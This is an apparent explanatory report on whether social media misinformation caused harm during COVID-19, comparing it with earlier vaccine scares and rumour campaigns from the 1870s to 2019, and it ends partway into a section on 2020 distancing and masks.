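# Social Media, the COVID-19 Infodemic and What It Suggests About AI in Future Crises

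## What the COVID-19 infodemic was and what is claimed about it

The COVID-19 infodemic was the flood of true and false information that accompanied the pandemic from its first weeks. Much of it spread through platforms, social media services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter (now X) that rank and distribute users' posts. Many officials and researchers blame the false information for vaccine refusal, ignored health advice, avoidable deaths and a lasting loss of trust in health agencies. Others think the evidence for these claims is weak. The dispute is now also part of a debate about AI. Some people treat COVID-19 as a precedent and argue that if social media could weaken the institutions that manage a pandemic, more capable AI might weaken those that manage other catastrophic risks. Others think AI could give people better information in a crisis than they had in 2020.

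### The pandemic and the agencies

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. On 30 January 2020 its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international public health emergency, the highest level of alarm in international law. He ended it at a press conference on 5 May 2023 (WHO, 2023). By then, countries had reported 765 million confirmed cases and 6.9 million deaths, and had given more than 13.3 billion vaccine doses, according to Global Issues' *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency* (2023).

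The real toll was much higher. Statisticians usually estimate it by counting excess deaths, those above the number past trends would predict. These include people who died because hospitals had no room for them as well as people killed by the virus. *World health statistics 2026* (WHO, 2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. It was also the first full year of vaccination, which is one reason so much of the argument about false claims concerns vaccines. For every reported death, there was about one additional death in 2020 and about nine in 2023, largely because countries tested less. Attempts to connect false claims to deaths therefore rely on death counts that depend partly on how much each country tested.

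WHO issues guidance, but governments make policy and don't have to follow it. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published recommendations on distancing, masks and vaccination, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which vaccines and treatments could go on the market. State and local governments issued most of the orders. In other countries, health ministries and national public health institutes did most of this work. People looking for advice in 2020 could therefore hear from several authorities at once, and the advice changed as the authorities learned more about the virus.

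### Where the word came from

David Rothkopf, who ran a company that gathered intelligence from public sources, coined the word "infodemic" in 2003 during the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus. In *When the Buzz Bites Back*, a Washington Post article, Rothkopf (2003) described "a few facts, mixed with fear, speculation and rumor", which modern technology relayed around the world. He meant mostly text messages, pagers, faxes, e-mail and news websites, working together with newspapers and television.

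Rothkopf worried about overreaction. SARS had killed a little over 500 people by the official count when he wrote, yet fear of it had badly damaged Asian economies, and the Asian Development Bank thought losses could approach $30 billion. In Guangdong, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, rumours led people to buy white vinegar as a disinfectant, and a bottle that normally cost 50 cents sold for as much as $18. But the rumours were right that there was a new disease, which health officials had refused to acknowledge. When a local newspaper printed an official denial in January 2003, the panic grew. Rothkopf concluded that governments protect themselves by building credibility, and should present the facts fully and quickly rather than suppress talk.

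Few people used the term "infodemic" until WHO popularized it in 2020. Simon and Camargo (2024), in their encyclopedia entry *Infodemic*, counted 54 items on Google Scholar that contained it up to the end of 2019, and more than 23,000 between 2019 and 2023. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 2 February described a "massive 'infodemic'" when the world had 14,557 confirmed cases and one death outside China. The term meant a glut of information, "some accurate and some not", in which people struggle to find sources and advice they can trust.

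This first definition covers true information as well as false, and describes the difficulty of telling them apart. Two weeks later, in a speech on 15 February that WHO posted as *Munich Security Conference* (2020), Tedros used the word more narrowly. He said that fake news spread faster and more easily than the virus and was "just as dangerous", and that WHO was working with Facebook, Google, Tencent, Twitter, TikTok and others to counter it. Journalists mostly followed the narrower use, and "infodemic" came to mean false claims about COVID-19.

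WHO's current definition, in *Infodemic*, also includes harm: an infodemic "causes confusion and risk-taking behaviours that can harm health", leads to mistrust of health authorities and can make outbreaks longer. Accepting this definition means assuming effects that still need to be tested. It is safer to use "infodemic" only for the flood of information, and "misinformation" and "disinformation" for the false part of it. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent of the people who spread them, and disinformation means such claims spread on purpose to deceive.

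Simon and Camargo would rather drop the concept of an "infodemic". They argue that an epidemic has one cause, which laboratories can sequence and trace, whereas information comes from many independent sources with different motives. People also choose what to read, believe and pass on, whereas they do not choose to catch a virus. News does not usually spread from person to person, since a single broadcast or post can reach millions at once. They add that in surveys during the pandemic, many people knew where to find reliable information and expressed high trust in scientists and health organisations. Simon and Camargo conclude that claims that an infodemic existed or caused major problems deserve scepticism.

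The objections to the metaphor are good, but they do not show that false claims were harmless. A false claim can change what people do without spreading like a virus. The surveys are also consistent with harm, because most people may have coped while a minority did not, and an unvaccinated minority can account for a large share of the deaths.

### The claim as a chain

In September 2020, nine international organisations, including WHO and the Red Cross federation, said in UNICEF's *Managing the COVID-19 infodemic* (2020) that technology was "enabling and amplifying an infodemic" that undermined the response to the pandemic. The International Peace Institute (2023), a think tank in New York, called the infodemic a major barrier to that response and said it had contributed to loss of life. When Tedros ended the emergency, he said that the pandemic had eroded trust between people, governments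 and institutions, and that "a torrent of mis and disinformation" had fuelled this.

Such statements run together several claims, each of which could be true or false separately:

1. A platform spreads a false or misleading claim further than it would otherwise have gone.
2. People see the claim. The usual term is exposure, meaning how many people saw a piece of content, and how often.
3. Seeing it changes what they believe or intend to do. The change that comes from seeing a piece of content once is its persuasive effect.
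4. The change in belief changes behaviour. For vaccines the test is uptake, the share of people who actually take them, which can differ a good deal from the share who tell a pollster that they will.
5. Because of that behaviour, more people fall ill or die.
6. The health agency loses the authority to lead, so that fewer people follow its next piece of advice.

Evidence for one link between misinformation and harm tells us little about the next. A post with ten million views does not reduce vaccination if all its viewers had already decided to refuse, and a persuasive post does little harm if hardly anyone sees it. The total effect is the share of people reached multiplied by the share persuaded, which explains some of the disagreement. If a rumour reaches 10% of adults and persuades 2% of those people not to get vaccinated, uptake falls by 0.2 percentage points. That looks negligible on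 a chart, but in a country with 250 million adults it is half a million people.

The sixth link is the hardest to isolate, because health agencies can lose trust in other ways. *Working together to tackle the infodemic* (WHO, 2020) lists delayed and unclear communication and inconsistency, alongside the infodemic, as threats to trust. Trust, which is whether people rely on an agency, also differs from trustworthiness, which is whether the agency's advice deserves it. Tedros acknowledged this in a 2024 speech, saying that health bodies "cannot assume or expect trust" and have to earn it (WHO, 2024). Causation may also run the other way, since people who have stopped trusting an agency have more reason to listen to its critics.

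When the nine organisations issued their statement, researchers had barely begun to test the links. WHO had held its first conference on infodemics that summer, and the resulting paper, *A Public Health Research Agenda for Managing Infodemics*, lists how to measure trust, behaviour change and exposure to misinformation among its leading open questions. Three years into the pandemic, *Measuring the burden of infodemics with a research toolkit* (Dunn, Purnat and colleagues, 2023) reported that very few studies had yet connected exposure and trust to what people did about their health.

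### How researchers test a link

The cheapest method is to survey people about what they have seen online and what they believe or do, then check whether the answers are correlated. Very often they are. *Social Media Use and Health*, a review of the field, reports that exposure to false health information is correlated with vaccine hesitancy, lower trust in health authorities and less adherence to advice. The obvious interpretation is that the exposure caused the rest.

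Vaccine-skeptical content, meaning content that discourages vaccination, whether or not it is false, may not have caused people to refuse vaccines, because people choose what they look at. Someone who already distrusts vaccines will seek out such content. Researchers call this self-selection, and it can produce a large correlation between seeing the content and staying unvaccinated even if the content has no effect. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 distrusted vaccines before the pandemic. Of these 200, 60% follow vaccine-skeptical accounts and 30% take the vaccine. Of the other 800, 10% come across the same accounts and 90% take the vaccine. Suppose that the accounts change nobody's mind. The 200 people who saw them (120 distrustful, 80 not) would still have a vaccination rate of 54%, against 84% among the 800 who did not, a gap of 30 percentage points.

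Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about earlier attitudes and comparing similar people, or by surveying the same people repeatedly. *Consequences of Online Misinformation on COVID-19* surveyed one panel in three waves to see whether reports of exposure came before a change in behaviour. The order of events is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a politician the respondent admires, led to both. People also remember poorly what they scrolled past, which can make a real effect look smaller than it was.

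A randomised experiment removes self-selection. Researchers randomly choose half of a group of volunteers to see a misleading headline about vaccines, show the other half something unrelated, and then ask everyone how likely they are to take the vaccine. Because chance alone decided who saw what, any difference beyond chance variation comes from the headline. But the setting is artificial. The volunteers look at the headline because they were asked to, usually see it only once, and report their intentions immediately. This kind of experiment provides evidence about the third link in the chain but doesn't settle the fourth.

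Sometimes circumstances expose people to different media almost at random, which gives researchers a natural experiment. The classic example is cable television. Viewers watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies often assign numbers for reasons that have little to do with local opinion. If people in towns where a given news channel has a low number behave differently in an epidemic, the channel is a plausible cause. Researchers can use this method to study real behaviour on a large scale, but they have to assume that the assignment was effectively random, which they can test but seldom prove. Social media platforms also provide few natural experiments, because the same app became available nearly everywhere at once.

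Modelling combines these methods to estimate a total that no single study could observe. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) first ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how much particular items changed people's intention to take a COVID-19 vaccine. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related URLs, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the URL. The result covers the second and third links in the chain for a whole country. However, errors at every step affect the estimate, which also assumes that glancing at a post in a feed affects people in the same way as seeing a headline in an experiment.

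### The two comparisons

Even a complete chain would not show how much of the damage platforms caused. That requires comparing the pandemic with the same pandemic in a world without social media. Rumours can cause panic buying without it, as they did in Guangdong, where people spread them by pager and text message and emptied the shops of vinegar. Television, politicians, relatives and the agencies' own mistakes would all have been present in 2020 anyway. Platforms also carried accurate advice. WHO published its guidance on Weibo, Twitter, Facebook and Instagram from the start, and notes that social media can fill gaps in information more quickly. Researchers cannot observe the net effect of platforms directly, so they have to approximate it from earlier epidemics and from cases where people's use of a platform or channel varied for some unrelated reason.

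Using COVID-19 as a precedent for AI also requires comparing the platforms of 2020 with what more capable AI adds or takes away. Officials have begun to bring AI into the discussion. Health Policy Watch's *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy* quotes Helen Clark, who chairs the vaccine alliance Gavi, mentioning people's use of AI in the same passage as polarisation and falling trust. AI could worsen some parts of the problem and ease others. It makes false claims easier to produce, which matters only if supply was what limited their reach. A chatbot that argues well could make a false claim more persuasive, but it could also correctly answer a frightened person's question at night, when health agencies aren't answering calls.

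## Before COVID-19: rumour and vaccine refusal, 1880s to 2019

People refused vaccines, broke health orders and believed dangerous rumours long before Facebook existed, so social media platforms cannot be a necessary cause of such behaviour. They may still make it spread faster, involve more people or become harder to reverse. Judging whether they do requires knowing what set off earlier episodes, how the claims spread, how much damage they did and how long recovery took.

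### Smallpox and the anti-vaccination leagues

In 1853 Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales, and in 1871 it tightened enforcement. Parents who refused faced fines, and some chose prison instead. Opponents argued that vaccination failed to prevent smallpox, that it caused other diseases and that compulsion violated their liberty. They were partly right about other diseases, because doctors often took material from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, and this occasionally passed on syphilis.

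Resistance was strongest in Leicester, an industrial town in the English Midlands. Ross (1967), in *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement, 1853-1889*, traces it to the smallpox epidemic of 1871–72, which killed 314 people there even though the town's medical officer had promoted vaccination diligently. Many residents concluded that the vaccine did not work. The authorities responded with prosecutions, which rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881, and courts sent parents to prison 61 times between 1869 and 1884. Uptake still fell, from 84% of babies born in 1873 (3,730 of 4,446) to 36% of those born in 1883 (1,732 of 4,819).

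Campaigners spread their message through pamphlets, election posters, public meetings and letters to newspapers. Their supporters included P. A. Taylor, one of Leicester's Members of Parliament. He had signed a parliamentary report in favour of compulsory vaccination in 1871, but changed his mind and became president of a London society that campaigned to abolish compulsion. In March 1885, more than fifty towns sent delegates to a demonstration in Leicester. The organisers claimed a crowd of up to 100,000, though historians think it was closer to 20,000, according to *The Victorian Anti-Vaccination Movement*.

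Leicester avoided the catastrophe that many doctors predicted because it had another way to control smallpox. From 1877 its health officials isolated patients in hospital, quarantined their contacts and disinfected their homes. James Grey Glover, a doctor who had inspected the town for the *Lancet*, a medical journal, pointed out in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that this system still depended on vaccines, because officials revaccinated the nurses, the inspectors and the rest of the patient's household. Vaccination also seems to have protected Leicester's patients from dying. In one outbreak, 1 of 178 vaccinated patients died, against 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients, according to *Progress in Medicine*. The two groups may have differed in age and health, but that would not easily explain a twentyfold gap. In the year to February 1905 Leicester had 262 cases, while Dewsbury,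 a much smaller town, had 560, according to *Small-Pox* (1905).

Gloucester, a city in the west of England, did much worse. By 1896, about 85% of its children were unvaccinated, and smallpox infected at least 1,981 people and killed 434. Residents then rushed to get the vaccine, and doctors gave nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months in a city of 42,000. But fear of smallpox didn't change most people's opinions of vaccination. At the next election, anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the city council, and by the 1920s more than 80% of the city's infants were again unvaccinated.

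In England and Wales, the share of unvaccinated infants rose from under 5% in 1873 to about a third by the end of the century. Doctors contributed by staying out of the argument. Many thought it undignified to debate pamphleteers and assumed the law would deal with anyone who refused. In 1898 Parliament gave in and let parents apply for an exemption on grounds of conscience, though compulsion did not formally end until 1948.

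### Masks in San Francisco, 1918 to 1919

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed as many as 50 million people worldwide. San Francisco, unlike most American cities, relied mainly on masks to fight it. About four in five residents were already wearing them when the city made them compulsory on 25 October 1918, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *San Francisco*, a University of Michigan history. The Red Cross called anyone who refused "a dangerous slacker", a wartime insult. Police arrested 110 people on 27 October alone, and judges fined most of them $5 and sent nine to jail.

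The mayor and the chief health officer then damaged the city's case for masks by attending a boxing match without them. A police photographer caught them, and both paid fines. Many residents wore chiffon or other thin cloth that could have given little protection. In Alberta, Canada, influenza cases kept rising after a mask order and public confidence turned to ridicule, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, a review of the evidence.

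San Francisco lifted its mask order on 21 November and reimposed it on 17 January 1919 after cases rose. This time, a few physicians, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors and other prominent residents formed the Anti-Mask League, and more than 2,000 people came to a meeting. The historian Brian Dolan explains in Gavi's *Masking Trouble* that the League's president, E. C. Harrington, was a lawyer and women's suffrage campaigner who already opposed the mayor on other matters. The city ended the order for good on 1 February because its health board judged that the epidemic had eased.

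San Francisco had nearly 45,000 recorded cases and more than 3,000 deaths, one of the higher death rates among large American cities. Most of the deaths came before the Anti-Mask League existed, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, concluded that nobody can say whether the protests affected the city's death rate. Howard Markel, a historian of epidemics, said in an article on History News Network that seven cities had mask laws by the autumn of 1918 and that organised resistance was the exception.

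### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 the CDC identified a new influenza virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, and blood tests indicated that more than 200 recruits had caught it from one another. The next flu season was months away, so there was time to make a vaccine. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

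Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, describe how the plan failed. Sencer directed the CDC at the time and Millar ran the programme, so they are well informed but not neutral. Newspapers reported the programme's cost as $1.9 billion when it was $137 million. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with it. Shortly after vaccinations began in October, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the deaths, but the press coverage was so heated that Walter Cronkite, the country's best-known television newsreader, criticised it on air.

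The decisive problem was real. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early monitoring suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among them as among the unvaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The absolute risk was small. The news agency UPI (2009) reported an estimate of about 500 cases among the more than 40 million people vaccinated, or roughly one in 80,000. That risk would have been worth taking in a pandemic, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, so the vaccine had no benefit. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after ten weeks, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

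Most of this was people drawing conclusions from a defensible risk the CDC had taken that turned out badly, rather than misinformation. Many writers say the damage lasted. Historians described "an enduring public backlash against mass vaccinations" in the UPI report, and a summary of the Institute of Medicine's *The Swine Flu Affair* refers to a progressive loss of credibility for health authorities. These are judgements rather than measurements, however, and the share of Americans over 65 who got an annual flu shot rose from about a third in 1989 to nearly two-thirds in 1997. Whatever people thought of the CDC, most older adults were taking its advice on influenza again within twenty years.

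### Rumours about AIDS

In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that often printed Soviet propaganda, published a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist" claiming that the American military had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. The KGB, the Soviet security service, was almost certainly behind it. This was an influence operation, a covert campaign to shift opinion through fake accounts, paid voices or planted stories. The Los Angeles Times (1987) explained that planting the story abroad let the Soviet press cite the Indian newspaper instead of itself when Western journalists wanted a source.

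For two years the story hardly spread. Then, in September 1985, the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread it. The telegram, which Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* reproduces from the Bulgarian archives, says the aim was to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from a secret weapons experiment that had gone out of control. By the end of that year the story had appeared in 12 other countries, according to *Coming in from the Cold*, a podcast from the American defence research organisation CNA. In 1986 delegates at a summit in Harare, Zimbabwe, received a brochure by Jakob Segal, a retired East German biologist, which made the story look scientific. In 1987 the American television network CBS repeated the Soviet accusation on its evening news.

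The KGB built on existing suspicion. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage says that in 1983 some gay Americans, angry at their government's slow response to AIDS, were already accusing it of creating the virus. Some Black Americans came to similar conclusions. They had good reason for distrust, because for forty years the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became available. The KGB named Fort Detrick as the virus's supposed origin and spread the story through an international network.

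It is much less clear how many people the campaign harmed. KGB officers told their Bulgarian colleagues that it was going very well, but they had an interest in saying so. Surveys in the United States and South Africa have found that people who believe AIDS conspiracy theories are less likely to get tested, take medication or practise safe sex. The beliefs may not be the cause, since people whom doctors have treated badly have reason both to believe the theories and to avoid clinics. In 1992 Russian intelligence admitted the KGB's role, but the Fort Detrick story still spread on the internet later.

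Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, may have been the most consequential reader of the Fort Detrick theory. Selvage says that Mbeki and his health minister picked it up online, along with several others. Mbeki publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus. In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that the delay had led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives. They compared the number of patients that South Africa treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number it could reasonably have treated, using its neighbours Botswana and Namibia as guides. They also estimated that about 35,000 babies had contracted HIV from their mothers because the government had not offered a cheap preventive drug.

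The total depends on how fast South Africa could have expanded treatment, which is a matter of judgement, but even half of it would make this the deadliest episode of the period. It also required very little public persuasion, because the government did not offer treatment to most South Africans with HIV. A false belief held by a few people in power did more damage than one held by millions could easily have done. A court order and street protests by patients did much to change the policy.

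### Vaccine scares in Britain and a boycott in Nigeria

Britain had two large vaccine scares before social media existed or had much influence. In 1974 doctors reported neurological illness in 36 children who had received the whooping cough vaccine. They thought such reactions were extremely rare, but the vaccination rate fell from 78.5% to 37% during the 1970s, according to *Public Perception of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccinations on Social Media*. Many parents kept refusing the vaccine into the 1980s. Newspapers and television spread the scare, and some doctors shared the parents' doubts.

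In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital, and 12 co-authors published a paper in the *Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. For eight of the children, parents or a doctor connected the symptoms with the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his co-authors wrote that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately. Newspapers covered the story for years, most heavily around 2002, after the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received MMR.

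In England the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. It did not return to 90% until 2011–12, although large studies in several countries had found no connection between MMR and autism well before then. By that time the journalist Brian Deer had revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, the *Lancet* had retracted his paper, and Britain's medical regulator had struck him off. Children who had missed their shots remained vulnerable, and in 2012 and 2013 measles infected about 1,200 people around Swansea, in Wales.

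In August 2003 the governor of the northern Nigerian state of Kano stopped polio vaccination there because of a false rumour that Western countries had contaminated the vaccine to sterilise Muslim girls or give them HIV. Clerics, radio and word of mouth spread the rumour. Datti Ahmed, a physician who led a national council on Islamic law, was among the most prominent of the religious and political leaders who repeated it. People in Kano had reason to distrust Western medicine. In 1996 Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on children there during a meningitis epidemic, and families said they had not understood it was an experiment.

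The boycott lasted 11 months and ended after Nigerian officials chose a vaccine from Indonesia, a Muslim-majority country. Nigeria reported 202 cases of polio in 2002 and 782 in 2004, and travellers carried the virus to more than a dozen countries that had been free of it. Nigeria recorded its last case of wild polio in 2016. No single rumour explains why that took so long, but the boycott by Kano's leaders let the virus regain ground when eradication seemed close.

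### The early platform years

By the late 2010s, most internet users in the Philippines used Facebook. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne fever. On 29 November 2017, after about 830,000 children had received it, the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The government suspended the programme within days. Senators held televised hearings, and the head of the Public Attorney's Office blamed the vaccine for children's deaths, often without medical evidence.

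Heidi Larson and colleagues, who track vaccine confidence at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, surveyed Filipinos in 2015 and again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%. Few surveys anywhere have found such a large fall. The surveys measured opinion rather than uptake, and measles vaccination had already been falling since 2014. In 2019 the country had more than 40,000 measles cases and over 500 deaths. Facebook helped people share the accusations, but the scandal began with the manufacturer's warning, and much of it took place on television.

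Samoa, a Pacific nation of 200,000 people, is the case people most often cite against Facebook. In July 2018 two children died after nurses mixed MMR vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* (Wawrzuta, Jaworski and colleagues, 2021) says that local activists then used Facebook to discourage vaccination, that coverage fell to 31%, and that the measles epidemic of late 2019 caused over 5,000 cases and 83 deaths. It treats the episode as evidence that online information is a leading cause of vaccine hesitancy.

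That conclusion goes too far, because the government had also suspended MMR vaccination for months after the two deaths, so parents who wanted the vaccine for their children could not get it. Even before the deaths, coverage had been too low to stop measles. Tonga and Fiji, where measles arrived at about the same time and most children had been vaccinated, reported no deaths, so low coverage clearly mattered. Nobody has worked out how much of the shortfall came from the suspension, from fear after the deaths and from Facebook. During the epidemic, Samoa made vaccination compulsory, arrested some of the campaigners and sent teams door to door. Coverage of eligible people reached 95% within weeks.

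In eastern Congo, the problem was distrust of nearly every authority. An Ebola epidemic began there in August 2018, in a region that had endured decades of armed conflict. The following month, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in Beni and Butembo. Only about 32% trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and about a quarter believed the epidemic was not real. People who distrusted the authorities or believed false claims were less likely to say they would accept an Ebola vaccine or seek care at a clinic.

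The survey took place early in the epidemic, when such evidence is most useful, but it could not establish whether false beliefs caused refusal or whether distrust caused both. In December the electoral commission gave residents further reason for suspicion by excluding both cities from the presidential election, citing Ebola, and many people decided that the disease was a political tool. Attackers repeatedly struck treatment centres. Historians have recorded hostility towards health workers in epidemics from European cholera in the 1830s to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, according to *Occurrences of Workplace Violence Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Even so, more than 300,000 people in eastern Congo took the vaccine. The epidemic ended in June 2020 after 2,287 deaths.

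### What platforms added

| Episode | Real event or grievance behind it | Prominent backers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicester, from the 1870s | Smallpox deaths despite vaccination; prosecutions | A Member of Parliament, local officials | None; Parliament allowed exemptions in 1898 |
| San Francisco, 1919 | Poor masks; officials who broke the rule | Physicians, a city supervisor | Order ended after two weeks |
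| US swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Guillain-Barré cases; no pandemic | Newspaper critics | Programme never resumed in full; flu shots later became common |
| AIDS rumour, from 1983 | Tuskegee; slow response to AIDS | Soviet and East German intelligence | Russia admitted it in 1992; belief persisted |
| South Africa, 2000 to 2005 | Distrust of Western medicine and drug companies | The president and health minister | Treatment expanded from 2004 |
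| MMR in England, from 1998 | None | A hospital doctor, newspapers | About 13 years |
| Kano, 2003 to 2004 | The Pfizer trial | The governor, religious leaders | Boycott ended after 11 months |
| Philippines, from 2017 | The manufacturer's warning | Politicians, the head of a public law office | Incomplete by 2019 |
| Samoa, 2018 to 2019 | A fatal nursing error | Activists | Weeks, under compulsion |
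| Eastern Congo, 2018 to 2020 | Armed conflict; exclusion from an election | Some local politicians | Distrust outlasted the epidemic |

The failures from before and after social media look very similar. Nearly all grew out of a real error, injury or grievance, and most were backed by someone with authority. MMR is the main exception, because the alleged injury was not real, but a respected journal had published the claim. A rumour with neither seems to need much more help to spread. The KGB's story had little effect for two years, until a state apparatus promoted it and a frightening epidemic gave people a reason to listen.

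These failures cannot be ranked by size because they were measured differently. Leicester's clerks counted vaccinated babies, San Francisco's police counted arrests, Chigwedere's team estimated years of life lost and Larson's team surveyed opinions. The cases are also famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often health campaigns failed before social media, or whether they failed more often afterwards. In 1947 New York City vaccinated about six million people against smallpox within a month, with little opposition, and few people remember it. To compare the two periods, researchers would need the same measure of uptake or compliance across many ordinary campaigns in each.

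The clearest change was that taking part became cheaper. The Victorian leagues paid for agents, lecturers and printing, and the KGB needed a friendly newspaper, a photocopier and several intelligence services. By 2018 a parent in Samoa could reach much of the country from a phone. Campaigners could also communicate across borders more easily. In 1897 Alex Wheeler, an English campaigner, sent an American medical journal a letter headed *Vaccination in the Light of the Royal British Commission*, thanking its editor for publishing opponents of vaccination. In 2019 activists in Australia and the United States could comment on Samoa's epidemic as it happened. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who then chaired an American group critical of vaccines, visited Samoa that June, and in November he wrote to its prime minister questioning whether the vaccine was partly to blame for the epidemic.

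The effect of speed is hard to judge, because claims travel faster online but refusal does not always spread as quickly. San Francisco's Anti-Mask League drew a crowd within weeks through newspapers and word of mouth, while MMR uptake took five years to reach its lowest point. Once a real injury has frightened parents, hearing about it a few days sooner may make little difference.

The best evidence on reach comes from Italy. Brugnoli, Delmastro and Gupta (2025), in *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines*, collected vaccine posts from 682 news sources on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. They relied on outside organisations, such as the news-rating service NewsGuard, to identify questionable sources, meaning those that regularly publish misinformation. Before the pandemic, these sources produced about a third of the vaccine content overall and about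 half of that on Facebook. Their posts also drew more engagement per follower than posts from other sources, up to 11 times as much at the median.

That multiple is a misleading guide to total engagement, because dividing by followers favours small pages with devoted readers. In raw numbers, reliable sources still attracted two-thirds of the reactions, comments and shares on vaccine posts before the pandemic. The researchers also use engagement as a measure of vaccine hesitancy, which it may not be, since people comment on posts they despise. Vaccine uptake in Italy rose even though questionable sources were driving much of the online argument in 2017. That year the government raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten and barred unvaccinated children from nursery schools. First-dose measles coverage among two-year-olds went from about 87% in 2016 to more than 94%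 in 2019.

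## Spring and summer 2020: distancing, masks and partisan media

Before there was a vaccine, governments could slow the virus only by changing how people behaved. In mid-March 2020 American officials began asking people to stay home and avoid crowds, and in April they also asked people to wear masks. Researchers could track the response almost daily using location data that companies collected from tens of millions of smartphones. They soon found a partisan gap in behaviour and began to ask whether television, politicians or social media had caused it.

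### The gap in distancing

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used data from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places. Between the last week of January and the week of 6 April, visits fell by 64%. Visits in Republican and Democratic counties changed at the same rate through February, then diverged in March. Part of the divergence was reasonable, since Democratic counties were denser, had more cases and issued stay-at-home orders earlier. After adjusting for these differences, and for income, occupations and the weather, the researchers found that a county where Donald Trump had won 81% of the vote in 2016 had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April than one where he had won 41%, and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May. They found no such gap in the same months of 2019.

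The partisan gap in distancing was real, but smaller than one might expect from the political argument about it. Visits in early April were at 36% of their January level, so a gap of 11.5% amounts to about 4 percentage points, compared with a total fall of 64. Strongly Republican counties reduced their visits nearly as much as strongly Democratic counties did.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with others by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%. Their beliefs differed more. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus in a month without distancing at 60.5% on average, and strong Republicans at 49.6%. Strong Democrats predicted that the country would confirm 231,000 new cases in April, and strong Republicans predicted 174,000. The true figure was more than 850,000. People sometimes give the answer that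 flatters their party rather than the one they believe, so the researchers offered half the sample a chance of a prize for accuracy. The gap did not shrink, which suggests that the two sides really believed different things.

Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, tracked 15 million phones a day between March and May and found 14% less distancing in counties that had voted for Trump. A county's vote predicted its distancing better than its case count, population density or median income did. The gap widened over the spring and persisted under stay-at-home orders, and infections and deaths later grew faster in the pro-Trump counties. The researchers warn in the publisher's summary, *People in the pro-Trump parts of the U.S. stayed at home less* (2020), that these are correlations. The virus also reached the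 big, mostly Democratic cities first, so some of the faster growth elsewhere would have happened later regardless of how people behaved. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University also advised caution because both partisanship and distancing are hard to measure.

The partisan gap persisted as people learned more about the disease. *Partisan Pandemic* (2020) found, from 1.1 million survey responses collected from April to September, that party explained people's willingness to stay home better than health concerns did, increasingly so among Republicans. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) tracked the gap to February 2021 and found it even among people at high risk of dying.

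### Masks

Wearing a mask is in some ways a better test of political loyalty than staying home, because masks cost little and people can wear them whether or not they can work from home. The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April, after weeks of advising healthy people against masks. Trump announced the new advice himself and said in the same briefing that he would not follow it.

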